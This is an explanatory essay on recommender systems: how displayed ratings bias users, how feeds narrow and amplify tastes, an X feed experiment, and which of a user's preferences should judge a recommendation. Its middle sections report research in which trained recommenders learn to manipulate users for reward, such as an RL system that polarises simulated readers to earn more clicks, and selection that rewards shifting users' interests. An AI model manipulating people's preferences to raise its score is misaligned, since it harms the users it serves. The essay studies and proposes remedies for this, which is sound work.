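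When the researchers described the recommender as being at an early stage of development, the difference between the high and low conditions was no longer statistically significant. Viewers may therefore have treated the displayed rating partly as information. Someone unsure whether a sitcom deserves three stars or four could reasonably give some weight to a system she trusts. But each group had about 30 people, which is too few to measure precisely how much trust matters.

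These pulls make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user would give a joke 3 stars on her own, and the system wrongly predicts 4.5. With a pull of 0.35 per star, seeing the prediction raises her rating by about 0.5, to 3.5. The measured error falls from 1.5 to 1, and the system then learns from a rating it partly produced. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that sellers could also exploit the effect by displaying inflated predictions. These experiments measured single answers, so they don't show whether recommendations change tastes permanently.

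### What can a designer do?

A designer can represent a user by a set of scoring rules instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, prove that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that otherwise satisfy the standard axioms. The person prefers one option to another only when the functions in the set agree. For the three videos, each function could have the form

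score = *w* × enjoyment + (1 − *w*) × informativeness

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. A scores higher than A-minus at every weight above 0, so the system can safely rank A first. A scores higher than B only if *w* is above 0.5. If the user's behaviour and answers show that her weight is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, the system can rank A above B as well. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, it should leave them unranked.

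Keeping the whole set of weights also gives the system a reason to show varied options. Suppose it has room for two videos and uses the single weight 0.6. The scores are 6 for A, 5.4 for A-minus and 5 for B, so it shows A and A-minus, which are two versions of the same sketch. A user who can watch A has no need for A-minus, and a user who wanted the documentary, B, tonight gets nothing she wants. A system that keeps the whole set of weights would drop A-minus and show A and B.

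The gain is easy to calculate for the user whose weighting changes every evening. If the system offers both versions of the sketch, she always takes A, which is worth 5.5 to her on average. If it offers A and B, she takes whichever suits her that evening, and the average rises to 6.75. A user with incomplete preferences has no such average, but offering her A and B lets her, rather than the system, make the comparison.

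Variety also has drawbacks. A longer menu gives users more chances to choose on impulse, and some people dislike choosing between things they can't compare. Variety also helps only if the items differ in ways that matter to the user, so a hundred sketches by different comedians would not help someone torn between comedy and news.

A system can also put off drawing conclusions about what a user prefers. A feed has to show something first, but the platform can keep offering documentaries to someone who passed over one, or let her save both videos for later. It can also ask her which she prefers, as long as she can answer "I can't say". Adomavicius and colleagues included a "not able to rate" option when they asked people to rate a list of television programmes. Without that option, an undecided person has to invent an answer, and the system will treat it like any other.

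Designers can avoid much of the bias from displayed ratings by hiding predictions until the user has given her own rating. The Minnesota researchers recommended interfaces that let people rate without looking at predictions. Changing how predictions appear helps less. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that graphical displays weakened the bias but did not remove it. Correcting the ratings afterwards works badly, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), probably because the bias varies so much between users and items.

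### Does it matter, if the feed needs an order anyway?

An engineer might reply that a recommender has to put some item first. If a user can't rank A and B, either order is compatible with the preferences she does have, so the system may as well choose one. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* gives this a formal basis by looking for the complete ranking closest to a person's incomplete one.

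The choice of method still affects the result. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), which concerns admissions to French universities, compares two ways of completing a ranking. One places each item as high as the person's judgements allow, and the other as low. For the three videos, the first method ties B with A at the top, and the second ties B with A-minus at the bottom. If the user had been indifferent between A and B, both methods would have tied them at the top.

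When a user hasn't ranked two items, showing them in an arbitrary order does little harm on one evening. It can do more harm if the platform later treats the user's clicks as evidence of a preference. People tend to click on whatever comes first, so if the system puts a comedy first, it will collect more clicks on the comedy, and these will look like a preference for comedy. A designer can prevent this by sometimes reversing the order.

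Average behaviour can be a biased measure of preferences even when a platform makes decisions about millions of people, because averaging reduces random noise but doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If single ratings have a noise of 0.6 stars, the average of 100 people's ratings has a noise of only 0.06. But if a site displays a rating one star too high to everyone, the average of the ratings they give will be too high by perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 stars, however many people answer.

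Averages can also mislead a platform when many users are undecided. Suppose every user has the incomplete preferences in the example, and a platform tests a feed of documentaries like B against its present feed of sketches like A. Users split evenly, so the platform switches to B, which costs less. Later it tests B against A-minus, which costs even less. Users split evenly again, and the platform switches to A-minus. Both tests were large and accurate, and neither showed that users preferred the existing feed, but every user now has a feed she ranks below the original. The platform would discover this only by testing A-minus against A, so it has good reason to keep some users on the original feed.

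## What happens when recommendations change the user's preferences?

The experiments with displayed ratings did not track participants' tastes over time. A preference shift is a change in a user's preferences over time, whether or not the recommender caused it. Someone may come to love chess because a video site kept recommending it, or because her daughter joined a chess club.

A recommender that changes users' tastes also changes the data it later learns from. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes this feedback loop, in which the system trains on people's choices and its output influences their later choices. For example, if a site recommends a few chess videos and a user grows to like chess, she watches more of them. The next version of the model learns from this and scores chess higher, so it recommends more chess videos to her.

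### A narrower feed without a change of taste

This loop can narrow a feed even if the user's tastes stay the same. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, the platform never learned who liked niche items because it never recommended them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues that a temporary campaign can break this pattern. Suppose a user would click on 20% of gardening videos but hardly ever sees one. If a campaign showed her 50 of them, she would click on about ten. The system would then raise its estimate of her interest, and her feed could contain more gardening long after the campaign ended, even though her taste hadn't changed.

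In simulations from *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, the variety of what each person consumed fell over time with every recommender and dataset. How often people adopted recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start, and had little effect on the later trend. A fall in variety could come from changing tastes, a system that has stopped offering alternatives, or both.

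### How a slight taste can grow

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook (2021) assume that people drift slightly towards recommended items they already tend to like, and away from those they don't. The recommender scores each item and picks items at random, favouring those with higher scores. Under these assumptions the user's preferences never settle, and even a slight liking for one category can lead to more and more recommendations from it.

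Suppose a user's taste for a category is a number *s*, and her chance of liking an item from it is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Each time she sees such an item, *s* moves 1% further from 0. If *s* starts at 0.2, she likes 55% of these items at first. After about 231 of them, *s* reaches 2 and she likes 88%. If *s* starts at −0.2, the same number of items takes her from 45% down to 12%. Her taste stays the same only if *s* starts at exactly 0. This amplification is faster when the system explores less, because it then shows mostly items she already likes.

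Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, reach a similar conclusion about bandit algorithms, which divide their recommendations between items predicted to do well and items still being tested. Their algorithm assumes tastes are fixed, while the simulated tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Algorithms that do less testing can polarise users. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns users' preferences correctly, so accurate predictions do not show that it has not changed them.

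Neither model measures whether, or how quickly, real tastes drift. People also get bored, which would counteract amplification. But the Facebook researchers also ran a test on a large video recommender. They identified users who consistently saw a lot of videos with borderline nudity, which the site's rules allowed, and ranked these videos lower for them. The users saw less of this material, and their overall engagement rose by 2%.

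So the recommender had been showing these people so many of these videos that even engagement suffered. YouTube found something similar when watch time rose after it demoted tabloid videos. The test doesn't show that earlier recommendations created the users' taste for the videos, or that ranking the videos lower reduced it. Users may simply have clicked on impulse and then left sooner.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

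*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that a feed can change what people think, from a seven-week experiment on X. In the summer of 2023, X's users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it. A total of 4,965 American users completed the study.

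Before the study began, 1,206 of the participants used the chronological feed and 3,759 used the algorithmic one. This allowed two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. The table shows the main results. Its last two columns give the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who did not.

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Effect of turning it on | Effect of turning it off |
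|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share of policy priorities matching those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically significant, although that experiment had three times as many people. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, turning the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 55th percentile. Turning it on made no measurable difference to which party people supported, how they felt about the other side, or how satisfied they were with life.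 Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

The accounts people followed help explain why the two experiments had such different results. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a larger share of posts from political activists, and less than half the chronological feed's share of posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

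People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, including those it had led them to follow, so they still saw posts from many of the same authors. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect when users moved to a chronological feed.

This explanation is plausible but uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like being in control. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference. The data on followed accounts cover only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and even fewer ran the extension.

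The experiment shows an influence on certain opinions, but it provides no evidence about people's taste in music or comedy. It also doesn't show that X meant to move people to the right. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts at the time were conservative. In another country or year, the same method might favour the left. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

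### When changing users raises the score

A recommender system can change its users' preferences even when doing so does not raise the score that training maximises. Some systems have an incentive to change them, in the sense that the change would raise that score, but this does not imply that the system has a plan or a wish.

Suppose engineers judge a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve, or because its users become easier to predict. The users' interests may have narrowed, or the people who were hard to predict may have left. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that an algorithm causes in its own data. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision-warning system helps drivers avoid the collisions it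 predicts.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulate a system that can get more clicks by changing users' politics. It recommends 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and training rewards it for the total number of clicks. One simulated user, strongly left-wing, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side raises their click rate on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

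If the system recommended only left-wing articles, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that it starts with right-wing articles, and that eight are enough to bring this user to the maximum (an invented figure). Those eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the 22 left-wing articles that follow would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. Starting with right-wing articles gets more clicks only if at least 15 recommendations count towards the score. A system that maximises the chance of the next click would never start this way, because a right-wing article has a 10% chance of being clicked and a left-wing one has a 40% chance.

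Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error what actions bring the most reward in the long run. It learned a strategy much like this one. For left-wing users, it mostly recommended left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of the session, which revealed where the user stood. It then recommended mainly right-wing articles for a quarter and left-wing ones for the rest. For right-wing users, it did the reverse. It also used this strategy on types of user absent from training, but not on a centrist, whom it had no way to polarise.

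A much simpler method got about as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though a safer one did nearly as well. It also means that a platform could rule out such strategies without losing many clicks, at least in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, who are far simpler than real people, so the study shows that an algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists.

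### Does it help to reward only the next click?

Rewarding the system only for what the user does next is an easy remedy to try for the problem in the arithmetic above, but Krueger and colleagues show that it can fail because of how engineers train the system. X's published formula takes roughly this approach.

In one experiment, an algorithm plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present score by half a point and raises its next score by a full point. If training counts only the present score, the algorithm should never cooperate, and a simple learner almost never did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and the algorithms often learned to cooperate. Each still learned only from its present score, but those that had cooperated tended to have higher scores when the researchers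 chose which to copy.

In a recommender, the equivalent of cooperating is giving up a click now to have more predictable users later. A company could accidentally select for this behavior if it tested several short-sighted systems for months and kept the one with the best figures.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic always increases a reader's interest in it, and where readers who dislike the top article become less likely to return. With the same selection among copies, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The additional change appeared only once accuracy passed 60%, so a weak system might pass a safety check that a better one would fail. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions, largely solved the problem in the game but not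 on the news site.

### Forecasting a shift and penalising it

A designer could also try to predict how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a four-step method for this.

1. **Learn from logs how users change.** The logs record which items the platform offered on each occasion and which one the user chose. A neural network reads this history and estimates her present preferences. A fixed rule then turns the estimate into a probability of choosing each item on offer, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices in the logs.
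2. **Forecast the effect of a new recommender.** The new system offers items to a simulated user, and the network predicts her choice. The simulation adds that choice to her history and repeats the process, which shows where her preferences would go.
3. **Compare the forecast with "safe" shifts.** One comparison is with no change at all, using her initial preferences. The other is with natural change, which the researchers approximate by simulating a user who gets random recommendations.
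4. **Penalise the difference.** The researchers ask how much the items she chose would be worth by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have developed naturally. The further these values fall below the value she now gives the items, the larger the penalty.

In the test, each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and an item is worth more the closer it lies to that direction. Users start near 130°. If value is the cosine of the angle between an item and a user's preferences, an item at 130° is worth 1 to a user who starts there. Suppose a recommender moves her preferences to 270°, where the simulated users choose more predictably and so engage more. An item at 270° is now worth 1 to her but −0.77 by her initial preferences, and a measure of engagement would record only the first value.

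Carroll and colleagues trained systems to maximise either immediate or long-term reward, with and without the penalty. The table gives the average total value of the items each user chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Preferences that judge the items | Immediate, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Immediate, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
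| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural change | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system had the highest engagement, but the items it led people to choose had negative value by both of the other standards. The system that maximised immediate reward shifted people's preferences in the same direction, but less. So a recommender can shift preferences substantially even when its objective gives no later reward for doing so.

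The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company might disagree. The rise in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised systems were trained to maximise it.

A more useful result comes from training with only a learned model of users, which is all designers would have in practice. A penalised long-term system trained entirely on simulated choices still scored 15.52 when the researchers tested it on the "true" users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly but badly underestimated how harmful the unpenalised one was, predicting a score of 7.17, more than twice the real figure.

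Even the "true" users were simulated. The researchers based the users' behaviour on an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient to satisfy, and set up the test so that the system would benefit from manipulating them. Real people's preferences change for many other reasons, and a platform would have to guess how those preferences relate to their choices. It is also debatable which shifts should count as safe. Tastes don't develop naturally when people are shown random videos, and a penalty for departing from initial preferences would also penalize a system for introducing someone to jazz.

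### Which preferences should count?

If a recommender turns someone who dislikes conspiracy theories into someone who loves them, he may be delighted with his feed. Whether the system has served him well depends on which of his preferences we use to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of making that judgment and find a weakness in every one.

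In their example, a man called Bob initially gives a conspiracy video a value of −100, but seeing one turns him into a believer, and he then gives each further video +100. If each video is scored using the preferences he has when he sees it, the totals after one, two and three videos are −100, 0 and 100. Over three or more videos, a system that maximises the total does best by converting him, although he would have objected at the start. The table sets out the eight objectives.

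| Objective | Preferences that judge each recommendation | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the user has at that moment | It can pay to change the user, as with Bob |
| Final | Those the user has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Those the user had at the start | The system can hold the user to views he would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | The system gives up on helping him improve on them, and may still influence him badly |
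| Constrained real-time | Present ones, but the system must leave their natural development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | The system ignores later harm, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | All those the user could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as none | Often only doing nothing passes |

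Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement are closest to the real-time objective, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. The 2022 penalty adds the initial and natural-shift objectives to the real-time one. All three standards are imperfect, and requiring a system to do reasonably well on each reduces the risk of relying on any one.

The initial objective looks the safest, since a system can't raise its score by changing the preferences used to calculate it. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he later changes his mind, the system will try to change it back. Periodically asking him for his preferences again may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

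Optimizing for a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and gives every further day a value of −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

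Looking only one step ahead does not remove the problem either. Clickbait earns a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less, and that harm appears only over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A longer horizon accounts for such harms, but it also lets a system gain from influencing users slowly, as with the 15 articles in the example above, so no single horizon avoids both problems.

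Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system influence someone only if none of his possible selves would be worse off than without that influence. For Bob, this rules out every conspiracy video. A cautious designer might accept that, but a feed has to show something, and it isn't obvious what a feed without influence would be. A chronological feed is one candidate, but on X the accounts in that feed partly reflected what the algorithm had shown people before.

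Carroll and colleagues do not think any formula will settle the matter, because the same numbers can fit very different cases. Suppose Bob at first gave difficult modern music a value of −100, then came to love it after hearing one piece. The arithmetic would be identical, but many people would be glad that someone had played it to him. To tell the two cases apart, a designer would need to know more than how much Bob likes each item before and after the change. It would help to know what he thinks of the change itself, a second-order preference that this framework can represent only indirectly.

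## What counts as a user endorsing what the system does?

Endorsement is a user's approval, on reflection, of what a system shows them or how it influences them. This definition doesn't specify when the user should reflect, how much they should know, or what exactly they are approving, and researchers have not settled these questions. For example, a user who came to love conspiracy videos may be glad of the change, but might object to it if they learned that the videos were false. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that work on recommenders lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, even though it justifies recommendations as a way of satisfying preferences.

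### Five standards for one evening

Maya, an invented user, watches celebrity gossip videos in bed for an hour every night. The table applies five standards to that hour.

| Standard | Question | Maya's answer | Does she endorse the hour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present choice | What does she do at 11 p.m.? | She keeps watching | Yes |
| Satisfaction afterwards | How does she feel about it at midnight? | The videos were fun, but she has lost sleep | Partly |
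| Judgement in advance | What does she want at noon for that night? | Twenty minutes of gossip | Only the first third |
| Informed, reflective judgement | What would she want if she knew the facts and thought it over? | Half an hour, without the made-up stories | Only some of it |
| Second-order preference | Does she want to be someone who wants this? | No, she would rather find gossip dull | No |

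Maya could give all five answers sincerely. Engagement ranking relies on the first, which is the easiest to observe. But it gives the same weight to a video she chose and one she barely decided to watch.

A user's satisfaction afterwards reflects drawbacks she ignored at the time, but it also depends on what she compares the experience with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two tests for suggesting outings, such as a trip to a restaurant across town. The first requires a good enough chance that the outing's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks. The second requires that the user not expect to miss out on something much better.

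Suppose Maya's hour is worth 1 to her on average, after subtracting the lost sleep, with a standard deviation of 2. If its value is normally distributed, the chance that it is worth at least 0 is 69%. The hour passes the first test if the platform requires a 50% chance and fails if it requires 80%. If she could have phoned her sister instead, a call worth 4, her average regret is about 3.1, which is a poor result on the second test. Uğurel and Yabe describe that test as a comparison with what the user would have chosen alone, but their formula uses the best option available. Alone, Maya might have watched repeats worth 0.5, and the gossip would then have been better for her on average than her own choice.

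An informed, reflective judgement is even harder to observe, because few people have all the facts and the time to think them over. A platform could supply some facts, but it would have to choose which. Maya might cut back on gossip if she learned that she spent 365 hours a year on it, but keep it if someone reminded her how often she and her sister talk about it. Kanwal and Tran point out in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences.

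### Noon against eleven o'clock

Maya's answers at noon and at 11 p.m. are conflicting choices about the same evening. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives an argument for each. The argument for the noon choice is that she is far enough from the temptation to avoid a lapse of self-control. The argument for the later one is that people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues assumes that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count.

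Bernheim and Rangel explain why Maya can't settle the matter by choosing which of her choices should count. She would have to choose before the evening's viewing, so she would again be judging from a distance, and the dispute is about whether such judgements deserve priority. She could then choose whether to trust that choice, but this leads to an endless series of choices, and those at different levels may conflict.

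### Wanting to want something

Second-order preferences are about a person's own desires rather than her choices. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, drew the distinction that most later writers use. Maya's desire to watch gossip is first-order, and her wish not to have that desire is second-order. Frankfurt was particularly interested in a person's wish for a particular desire to be the one she acts on, which he called a second-order volition. A sociologist might want to feel the pull of gossip to understand it, without wanting to give in to it. She would have a second-order desire to want gossip, but no second-order volition to act on that want.

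A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare summarises Frankfurt's best-known example, which compares two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants the desire not to take it to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. Two users could likewise have identical viewing histories, though one watches gossip against her own wishes and the other has never thought about it. The second-order standard settles the first user's case but not the second's, so a platform that relied on it would still need another standard for many people.

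A critic can also ask why second-order preferences should be final. Maya might wish that she were less of a snob about gossip, which would be a third-order preference. Frankfurt later replied that a person makes a desire her own by deciding to identify with it. That may explain which desires are truly hers, but she could still identify with a desire that makes her life worse.

### When is influence manipulation?

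In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that telling manipulation from acceptable influence requires knowing what users think of their own preferences. They call these attitudes meta-preferences, another name for second-order preferences.

Ashton and Franklin start from remedies that judge a preference shift by its causes, such as the penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed. But people welcome some of the shifts that a system causes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Suppose a video site taught him to like them, and had the same effect on someone who was content to dislike them. The two shifts would have the same cause and size, so a test based on those alone would have to allow both or forbid both. To treat the shifts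 differently, the system must know what each person thinks of the change.

Ashton and Franklin separate several attitudes that a platform could confuse. A guilty pleasure is something a person likes but wishes she didn't, yet she may not want to lose it in future. People also care how their preferences change. A user might be happy to learn to love chess by trying it, but object if the platform hid everything else until she gave in. A platform can fail her by changing her preferences against her wishes or by preventing a change that she wants.

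One proposal is that a system that could predict how an item would change a user should ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This would be difficult to apply to a feed, where a slight taste can grow into a strong one over hundreds of recommendations. No single video would justify asking for consent, so users would have to consent to the whole series.

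The argument gives good reason to think that a test for manipulation needs second-order preferences, but they may not be enough. Suppose Maya wants to like chess, and the platform gets her interested with false stories about actors who play it. She welcomes the result, but the platform has deceived her. Ashton and Franklin could reply that she would object to the method if she knew the stories were false. Other accounts impose conditions on the method directly. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, accepts influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and allows informed refusal. The false stories fail this test because they are not transparent, even if Maya is happy with the result. The designer still has to know the user's goals to apply this test.

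According to Ashton and Franklin, a person can know how a system influences her and still be manipulated. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) also accepts that manipulation can be open, but treats open manipulation as ethical when someone has made an informed, voluntary decision to join something that she believes will change her behaviour. An app that nags its users to exercise could meet this condition, but a gossip feed that Maya opened for amusement would not.

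### What twelve seconds of watching can mean

If platforms need to know second-order preferences, they might hope to infer them from engagement. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that they can't. He imagines scrolling past one video, *x*, and watching another, *y*, for twelve seconds. There are at least six explanations:

- He enjoys videos like *y* and wants more of them.
- *Y* caught his eye, but he has no preference between the two kinds.
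- *Y* caught his eye, but he considers such videos a waste of time and would prefer ones like *x*.
- *Y* caught his eye, but he considers both kinds a waste of time and would prefer a third kind, *z*.
- He wasn't watching at all, because his spouse was talking to him.
- He watched *y* because he hated it, and wants no more like it.

The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case, although the right response ranges from showing the user more videos like *y* to showing none. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen. An observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

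Brown illustrates the conflict with a passage from Schuster and Lazar's *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* (2024). Someone may click on headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, yet prefer to be less easily drawn to them because she cares about accurate information and getting things done. A system that learns from her clicks will show her more of them. Brown concludes that a recommender could hardly respect second-order preferences like hers without asking users about them.

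The argument is convincing for a single viewing, but a longer record would rule out some of the explanations, since his spouse presumably doesn't speak only during videos like *y*. Some actions also express a second-order preference quite directly. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their phone use and kept them through the final weeks. So behaviour can reveal such preferences if a platform gives people ways to act on them other than clicking and watching. A time limit still doesn't show which videos someone would prefer to want, so Brown's case for asking people holds up well there.

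### Why the system should explain itself

Brown also wants recommenders to explain their recommendations, because people draw conclusions about themselves from their feeds. He describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who began to question her sexuality after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist, and who then realised for herself that she was bisexual.

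In one invented case, Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She mistakenly concludes that she behaves like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives. The system chose the posts mainly because she lives in a part of London with many Muslim residents. An explanation that "users like you" engaged with the posts would not have helped her, because it would not have told her whether "like you" referred to her habits or to where she lives.

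Asking users what they want can make such discoveries less likely. If Spotify had always asked House what she wanted to hear, she would probably never have requested the playlist. Brown suggests that the system disclose its guess when it asks. For example, it could tell a user that she often engages with content popular among a certain group, then ask whether she would like more.

Schuster and Lazar give another reason for systems to explain their recommendations. They describe someone who reads a depressed friend's posts because he finds the drama as gripping as a soap opera, and who dislikes this about himself. The feed shows him posts he ought to read, but it encourages him to read them for a reason he rejects. Nobody can yet translate a neural network's calculations into reasons for showing a particular post, and Schuster and Lazar argue that users can't endorse reasons the system can't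 provide.

This seems too strict a requirement for endorsing a feed. People reasonably trust a friend's taste in films without knowing how she chooses them, as long as her suggestions turn out well. But the man in the example could not tell from a record of good suggestions whether his feed was appealing to his concern or his curiosity.

### In defence of what people do

Asking people what they want to want also has problems. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, contrasts his pretentious account of his musical taste with the record of what he plays. People also say they want a town centre with independent bookshops, then order their books online until the shops close. Maya can say she wishes she found gossip dull without giving anything up, but she gives up sleep to watch the videos.

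That is a good reason to take her viewing seriously. However, it favours choices that involve a sacrifice over mere statements, and Maya can make such choices at noon as well. If she pays for an app that locks her phone at 11.20 p.m., she has backed her judgement with money in advance. Most participants in the phone experiment similarly accepted limits that they could not easily override.

Reflection can also make people snobbish or conformist. Maya's only reason for wishing she found gossip dull may be that her colleagues sneer at it. In other cases such pressure does far more damage. If House had grown up believing that attraction to women was wrong, she might have wanted not to feel it, and a recommender that followed this second-order preference would have hidden the series that helped her understand herself. This objection has less force against Brown's account, in which self-understanding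 matters as well as acting on desires one endorses. A defender could count only the second-order preferences that people would keep if they had accurate information and were free from pressure. But someone would then have to decide which influences distort a preference and which are part of any upbringing.

The recommender may be one of these influences. After a year of videos joking that everyone has a guilty pleasure, Maya might stop minding hers. Ashton and Franklin accept that a system could change people's second-order preferences first, and then change their other preferences with their apparent approval. They think second-order preferences are more stable, since a fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they do not know how easily a recommender could change second-order preferences. A platform could check for such changes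 by recording users' answers before they have spent much time on it, although strictly following people's initial preferences has the drawbacks described earlier.

A platform is paternalistic when it replaces a user's judgement with its own. If its managers hide gossip from Maya because they have decided it is bad for her, they overrule her about her own evening, which she probably understands better than they do. Enforcing a limit she set is different, because the decision was hers, even if she resents the limit at 11.20 p.m. It is harder to judge a platform that infers from her behaviour that she would approve of a limit and imposes one without asking.

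### Setting aside only mistaken choices

Bernheim and Rangel try to keep choice as the guide to welfare while allowing for error. They describe each choice by the options on offer and by circumstances, such as timing or the default setting, that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect a judgement of welfare. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any of the circumstances that count.

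An analyst may exclude choices a person made while misunderstanding her options, whether she overlooked some of them, forgot a relevant fact or wrongly forecast the result. Such a choice is a mistake if it conflicts with her choices in other circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. An analyst can disregard that choice without a theory of the good life, because the visitors choose differently when they notice the traffic.

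Clickbait is a clear case for the method. Suppose Maya clicks on a video whose title promises photographs of a secret wedding, but always skips such videos when she knows they contain none. Her two choices conflict, and she clicked because of a false title. Once an analyst excludes that click, skipping the video counts as better for her.

Suppose a user spends an hour on a recommender system every night. At noon she chooses to stop after twenty minutes, but at 11 p.m. she chooses to continue, and she understands her options both times. Bernheim and Rangel's welfare criterion ranks neither choice above the other, so it doesn't determine whether she is better off stopping or continuing. They would rather accept this than invent a true preference for her.

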